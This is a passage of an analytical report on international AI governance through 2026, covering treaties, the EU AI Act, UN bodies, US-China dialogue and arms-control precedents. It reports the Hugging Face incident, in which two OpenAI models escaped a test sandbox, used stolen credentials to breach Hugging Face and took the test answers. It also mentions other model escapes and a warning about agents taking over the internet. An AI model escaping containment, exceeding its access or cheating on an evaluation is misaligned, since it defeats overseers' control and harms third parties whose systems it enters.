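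In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Paris statement listed "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities, making it one of the few agreed texts to mention monopoly, but it did not require signatories to act on it. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China once again endorsed the same declaration, but it dealt mostly with wider use of AI. From Seoul onward, the number of signatories rose as the texts dealt less with frontier risks.

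### A treaty with security exemptions

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human-rights organization of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect once five signatories, including three Council members, have done so.

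Parties to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the systems' risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

The convention's exemptions cover much of what an accord on frontier AI would have to control. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defense, or research on systems not yet in use unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. For private companies, a state may apply the convention's duties directly or choose other measures with the same aim. A country could therefore ratify the convention and still let its army or a company train a model of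 any size.

No international inspector checks compliance. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties, first within two years of joining and then at intervals.

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter checks on frontier developers, although it is a law for the EU's 27 members and not an accord between rivals. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine the models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The law exempts military systems and sets no maximum size for a training run. In the summer of 2026 the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China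 divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In 2023 Guterres named the IAEA, the civil aviation agency and the climate panel as possible models for a UN body on AI. The UN has so far built something like the climate panel. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the new panel to a report by Guterres's advisory body, which shifted the discussion from principles to institutions. The General Assembly then created two institutions in August 2025, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

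The panel, led by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has 40 members and a three-year mandate. The General Assembly approved its membership in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. In its first report, the panel warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

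The panel made no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that its leaders feared recommendations would politicize the evidence. Leaving them out makes the report easier for governments to accept, but it gives the panel a very different role from that of the Montreal Protocol's experts, whose findings directly inform decisions about binding limits.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It was the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members along with companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments ranked building countries' AI capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. A White House adviser spoke for the United States and emphasized adoption and economic growth.

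In Geneva, Guterres asked countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risks and assign responsibility (Johnson, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). He also proposed that companies pledge to test, under independent oversight, whether any AI accessible to children poses dangers to them. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, and its present mandate ends with that session.

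### Two groups of partners

China is building its own AI institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partner nations, mostly poorer countries outside the West. That count may be lower because it excludes China.

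Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and its headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai. They have announced no limits on models and no inspectors. The organization could give countries an alternative to American AI, but China has its own frontier AI industry, so those countries might only replace dependence on American AI with dependence on Chinese AI.

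The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of a June 2026 summit in Washington, its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

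Pax Silica includes some of the countries that a supplier agreement on chips would need. So far its members have used their position to protect their own supplies, and no buyer has to accept safeguards on data centers to get chips.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, took a smaller step that month at Évian in France, where its leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents with the heads of several AI companies. Their clearest commitments on AI were about protecting children, including measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

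### The call for a slowdown

While governments were building these forums, people inside the AI companies began to ask for something stronger. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind. More than 1,200 employees had signed within about a day, and the number later reached 1,386.

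The signatories asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI research that AI itself carries out, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that those he spoke to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to confirm that everyone was doing so.

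The statement followed the Hugging Face incident, which Nolan describes in more detail. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

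On September 12 Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. He warned that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI sells data-center capacity to Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment that a Google researcher attached to the July statement.

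The executives agreed more on a slogan than on a policy. Altman, like Amodei, promised access for outside evaluators, but the executives named no common limit. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to require tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones, and to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. Critics saw self-interest, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The companies' request for an antitrust waiver added to such suspicions.

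An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. It explicitly rules out a licensing system. Although the administration refused a general rule, it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market on its own authority the same month. When Trump met Xi in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

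### What the United States and China agreed in September

The American and Chinese governments had little experience of discussing AI with each other. Their first official talks on it, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint commitments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American controls on chips. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led Beijing's side, rather than the officials who usually negotiate the technical side of AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI back on the agenda in May 2026, but said skepticism about official talks was appropriate.

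Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that month to open a new dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration. The results came out at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, on September 25 and 26.

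The United States and China both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The ministry also said that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

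The White House soon set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Read strictly, his position rules out nearly every accord with an international inspectorate, but still allows agreements that each country checks with its own satellites and spies, or inspections that two governments arrange between themselves.

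### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need a habit of talking before an emergency. But the two governments have not said when they must use the channel. Stan notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

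Older agreements were much more specific about when a government must send a notice and what the notice must include. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to announce every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the date, the launch area and the area of impact. A 1986 convention, drafted after the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radioactive material across a border.

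The Hugging Face incident shows a gap in the AI channel. Before the September summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. This incident might not qualify, because an American company's models broke into another company based in the United States. If the models had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours that no government had ordered the attack.

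The US government might not have known either, because OpenAI took days to connect the intrusion with its own test. A channel between governments therefore depends on how quickly companies investigate and report to their own government, and the September announcements did not require them to do so.

A government may also hesitate to send a warning, because reporting that an unreleased model has escaped would reveal what the model can do. The two sides have not said whether the recipient must keep such a report secret or may use it as grounds for sanctions. Even if one government sends a warning, the other may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

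Despite these gaps, officials could use the channel in an emergency for anything they considered urgent, and a vague promise was quicker to agree on than a list. But nobody could show that a government had broken the promise by staying silent, so the channel does little to build the confidence that mutual restraint requires.

### November: Paris, Shenzhen and New York

Smaller groups kept producing declarations. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate." That phrase lets each company decide when to admit a tester. The signatories set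 no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US wanted its dialogue with China to prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would be a modest form of cooperation on safety research.

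Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one rule for military AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports Xi's more general statement that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

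In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would extend human control to all major military action. It came only nine months after both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. The General Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI, and a UN expert group is still discussing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, as Hickok and colleagues report.

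But the wording Bessent gave is weak, because "involved" may mean much less than "in control". An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour, at about seven seconds each, is involved in every strike. Neither government has defined a "major" operation or explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A rival could not check compliance with satellites, because an attack looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it.

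The leaders produced even less on civilian AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a shared wish for at least minimal guardrails but said the two had not discussed what these would be. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. It is unclear whether the delegations to the AI dialogue held the separate exchange they had planned for November.

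On November 23 Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the November 2027 deadline. No major AI power had committed to his timetable by early December.

### What is on the table in Miami

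The next occasion is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on December 14 and 15. Its published themes include "super intelligence" (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). A White House official said the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that the summit was mainly a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

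That meeting would be the leaders' fourth of the year. They could use it to agree on what counts as an incident or to put the understanding on military AI in writing. Trade talks will leave less time for AI, since the two governments also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

As of December 5, 2026, the EU's law comes closest to having inspectors, and the Seoul promises come closest to a limit on training, but no agreement combines the two.

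| Agreement | Binding? | Limits frontier training? | Requires alignment research? | Addresses monopoly? | Outside checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | No | No | No | In words only | No |
| Seoul company promises, 2024 | No | Only at levels each company sets | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | On states that ratify | No | No | No | States report on themselves |
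| EU AI Act, 2024 | In 27 countries | No | Requires testing and risk reduction, but no set research | No | European Commission |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | No | No | No | Discusses unequal access | No |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Founding agreement only | None announced | None announced | Offers wider access | None announced |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
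| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

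## Why an AI treaty is harder to build than a nuclear one

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each had thousands of warheads ready to fire at the other, so rivalry alone cannot explain why governments have not accepted a binding limit on frontier AI. Other explanations concern the technology, the companies that own it, the evidence of danger and the slow pace of treaty-making.

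### One technology with many uses

Nuclear fission is used mainly in power stations and bombs, while an AI model can review a contract, help diagnose a disease and search a bank's software for weaknesses. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rules designed to stop a weapon from spreading do not suit such a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so many countries could accept tight controls on it, but similar controls on AI would affect almost every industry.

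Historians argue that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology too. Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements over where that line lies. Even nuclear explosions were once considered potentially peaceful. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members the benefits of peaceful explosions, which engineers hoped to use to dig canals, and India called its 1974 test peaceful. The 1996 test-ban treaty would prohibit nuclear explosions for any purpose.

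A compute threshold could be a negotiated line of the same kind, but nuclear negotiators could base theirs on physical differences. Uranium enriched to 4 percent cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and an inspector can measure the enrichment. An AI model that helps a bank find a flaw in its software could help a thief exploit the same flaw, and an inspector cannot tell from the model's weights what a user intends. Röhrlich's point therefore supports limits on training better than limits on use.

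Horowitz and Kahn also see no ingredient of AI that governments could withhold as they withhold plutonium. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. On this view, chips come closest, but smuggling, Chinese competition and better algorithms weaken control over them, so export controls can delay other countries but cannot shut them out permanently. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best chips will not prevent most of the uses that matter.

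Supporters of an accord can accept much of this, because they mainly want to stop the next, more dangerous models. Some countries also evaded nuclear export controls, but the controls still made bombs slower and more expensive to build.

Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly better AI model makes it only slightly stronger. This makes restraint easier, because a state that stays a little behind loses little, but it also leaves inspectors with no event as clear as a first nuclear test to watch for. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might have the same all-or-nothing effect as the bomb, though they call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years will find their case much less persuasive.

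### Governing AI sector by sector

Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt the institutions that already govern the areas where people use AI. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the Law of the Sea convention.

In aviation, governments agree on safety standards through the UN's civil aviation agency, and each applies them to its own airlines. If American officials find that a country supervises its airlines poorly, they stop those airlines from adding flights to the United States. An AI standard could be enforced in a similar way if countries with large markets refused AI services from countries that did not require the agreed tests.

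Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also recommend the drug regulator as a model, along with the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its radio rules. Sector-specific rules would work well for many everyday harms. But an aviation regulator reviews an AI system only when someone wants to put it in an aircraft. In the Hugging Face incident, models escaped during a company's own test, where no sector regulator had authority.

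Drug regulators have more power because they can stop a trial long before a product goes on sale. A similar power over AI training would amount to licensing, which President Trump's June order ruled out. These alternatives can also be slow. Governments spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea convention and waited another 12 for it to take effect, and the United States has never ratified it.

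In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for binding global rules in an earlier statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, from 2010 to 2018. In *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, his successor, Fernando Arias (2025), credits the destruction of declared chemical weapons to members' acceptance of strict verification.

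Smallpox eradication is probably the best precedent from infectious disease. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and supplied much of the vaccine, an American ran the program, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But eradication did not require either superpower to give up an advantage, and the Soviet Union was secretly turning the same virus into a weapon. The campaign is therefore good evidence that rivals can fight a common danger together, but weaker evidence that they would give up a technology each hopes will help it win.

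### Private owners

Governments built the first atomic bombs and have controlled nuclear weapons ever since, but companies build frontier AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) consider this a bigger obstacle than rivalry between East and West. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) writes that the US military used to drive technological change but now depends on civilian companies. The US government therefore has a military reason to avoid burdening them.

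*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), compares a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 with the €1 billion the EU allocated to implement and enforce its AI Act. The comparison is loose, because the companies are buying data centers and a regulator mostly needs staff. Still, a regulator that cannot test a frontier model itself has to rely on what the developer reports.

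Private ownership did not prevent the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to FAS's *CWC Timeline*, the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant in February 1989 to find procedures that would satisfy inspectors without disrupting business. The Soviet Union and others then ran similar trials, and the main American chemical industry association came to support the treaty. But those companies had less to lose than AI companies would, because they did not depend on selling chemical weapons, while a limit on frontier models would restrict an AI company's main product.

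### Does an accord need a disaster?

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world what nuclear weapons could do, and AI has had no comparable disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis, because a crisis shortens deadlines and makes it harder for any one government to block action. They think better summits cannot overcome the rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions, powerful companies and disagreement over basic facts.

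Disasters sometimes lead to new international rules. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a convention on reporting nuclear accidents was in force. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks. But WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017, led to little new international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet governments mostly acted separately.

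From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to agreement when it hurts all the major powers equally and suitable institutions already exist. They also warn that countries left out of the response may have to live with rules written by others, as many poorer countries did after the financial crisis. An AI accident that hurt only one power could make agreement harder, since the victim might suspect an attack.

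Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* reports that talks on banning chemical weapons made little progress until the 1980s, then sped up late in that decade because of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War.

However, Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An arms race came first, and governments took 12 years after the bombing to create the IAEA and nearly 25 to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. Governments have also signed treaties without a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there, and governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments gave up fairly little in both treaties, which may be why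 they needed no crisis to agree.

Chesterman and Hall reply that if governments wait for a crisis before building serious institutions, they "will already have failed." The two authors want a coalition of willing countries to start an international AI agency without waiting for the United States and China. The agency would collect evidence, support common testing standards and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. It could start quickly, but without the two leading AI powers it could not limit most frontier training.

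The two positions are closer than they look, because Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare by drafting treaties, agreeing on what would trigger emergency powers and developing ways to shut down dangerous models. To see how much preparation could help, suppose a frightening but limited accident has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, and an irreversible disaster has a 2 percent chance. If governments act only after the accident and then need four years to stop the danger, the chance that disaster strikes before they finish is about 16 percent. If they have everything ready and need only six months, it falls to about 10 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk is that the disaster comes before any warning accident, which only earlier action could prevent.

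Smaller warnings about AI have not had the effect of a disaster like Chernobyl. In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk asked why governments that acknowledged the need for AI rules had not acted, and said that delay benefited the technology companies (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). A week later he called the companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that models escaping from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic had intensified the debate. By December, the debate had not produced a binding limit.

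### Doubts about the danger and fear of falling behind

A government has little reason to give up a valuable technology over a danger it does not believe in. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, whereas nuclear weapons had posed a known and measurable risk from early on. The escapes of 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but they do not show how bad a larger failure would be. Companies run most of the tests that could settle the question and have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

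Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) identify three barriers to cooperation on AI: disagreement over priorities, competition between states, and dysfunctional international institutions. They recommend strengthening existing institutions and improving coordination among them, which they consider more realistic than creating new ones.

Governments can cooperate on one danger without agreeing about all of them. Thomas Greminger, quoted in GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), says the United States and China are apparently exploring ways to keep malicious groups from getting the most powerful models. This would make both countries safer without requiring either to slow down. The superpowers shared a similar interest when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement of this kind would also protect the two countries' lead over everyone else, and India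 complained that the treaty did the same for the nuclear powers.

Limiting the leading powers themselves is harder, because each fears that the other will use the delay to get ahead. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. The United States and China share no comparable idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

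McNamara suggests borrowing a Cold War method called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side publicly makes a small concession, invites the other to match it, and goes further only if the other side does. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But nobody can yet detect a secret AI training run as reliably as countries could detect a nuclear test from far away.

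### Treaties take years

AI developers release new models every few months, but major arms treaties have taken more than a decade.

| Treaty | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | Years from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 |
| START I | May 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | August 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 28.7 |

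According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. China and France joined the treaty only in 1992, 34 years later. The table's figure for chemical weapons starts from the day the subject went on the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva. Counting from the American draft of April 1984, which became the basis for negotiation, gives 13 years. UNODA counts 12 years of negotiations before the conference adopted the text in September 1992.

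Politics caused much of the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) recounts how the Soviet Union left the talks when the United States deployed new missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union broke up soon after signing the treaty, and its successor states had to agree on who would take over its obligations. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the five parties exchanged their ratifications in Budapest on December 5, 1994.

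START I took three years and four months to go from signature to entry into force. A delay that long would badly weaken an AI accord. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, then by the time a fixed compute cap took effect, developers could stay under it and still train a model that would have needed about 400 times as much compute when governments signed.

Treaties can take effect sooner when negotiators have earlier work to build on. New START took less than two years from the start of talks to entry into force, partly because it adapted the inspections of the first START. Governments can also apply an agreement provisionally before it takes effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade, operated that way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Governments could apply an AI accord provisionally too, but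 they would first need to agree on its substance, as those trading countries had.

### Sixty-seven senators

American ratification is an extra obstacle. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. Congressional Digest's *Arms Limitation Treaties Timeline* records that the Senate approved START I by 93 votes to 6. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by only 74 to 26, more than three years after the president sent it to the Senate. The United States took 50 years to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war.

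Negotiators can make a treaty less dependent on any one legislature by letting it take effect once a set number of countries ratify it, whichever they are. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries, and the United States ratified it four days before it took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 specific countries, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. An accord on frontier AI could use the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, but it would achieve little without the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips.

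American presidents can also make international agreements without treaty ratification. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses. The 2015 Iran deal was easier to conclude because it did not go to the Senate as a treaty, but the next president abandoned it. Ratification offers only limited protection against this, since the same president also withdrew from the INF Treaty without a Senate vote.

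Governments can also act in parallel without signing anything. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Neither side got the right to inspect the other's cuts. Parallel promises on AI could be a quick first step, but each government would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to check them.

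### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn's criticism is strongest against anyone who wants to copy the nuclear regime whole. Hatz finds that few scholars use the regime that way. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence and strategic stability, while others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that rivals would stay close behind even with wartime secrecy. AI developers therefore should not delay safety research until they are about to build a powerful system. Others revive radical ideas, such as international ownership of dangerous technology, on the grounds that governments once took them seriously.

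The scholars in Hatz's review tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is more than a weapon. Many see verification as a central problem, but they disagree about how far inspectors could overcome it. Some think secrecy could help control a dangerous technology, while others think it would destroy the trust that cooperation needs. Several would combine parts of different institutions instead of copying one.

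Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies can be informative, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the comparison, but the review probably overstates how useful scholars find it. It excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendations for AI, and many outright critics would fall into one of those groups. Nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can test whether a different policy would have worked better.

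### What research could change

Research could remove some of the technical obstacles. One study in Hatz's review argues that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than verifying past nuclear treaties if researchers focus on chips and develop the methods early. Another, drawing on the INF Treaty, recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Lawyers and diplomats could also draft treaty texts now, which would save time whenever governments became willing to use them.

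Better evidence about the danger would help too, especially if scientists from rival countries produced it together. But two governments that accept the same estimate can still make different choices. If both believe racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, one may consider that intolerable while the other accepts it to stay ahead.

Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation finds that complex safety technology takes more trust to share. Researchers could make AI safety tools simpler or separate them from secret work, but they cannot make a government believe that its rival will use the tools honestly, because that also depends on politics.

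According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the two leading powers object to a treaty for different reasons. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, a problem that confidential testing might eventually solve. The United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and it currently prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. Inspection technology cannot overcome that objection, which would require Washington to change its policy and a Senate or Congress willing to support the change.
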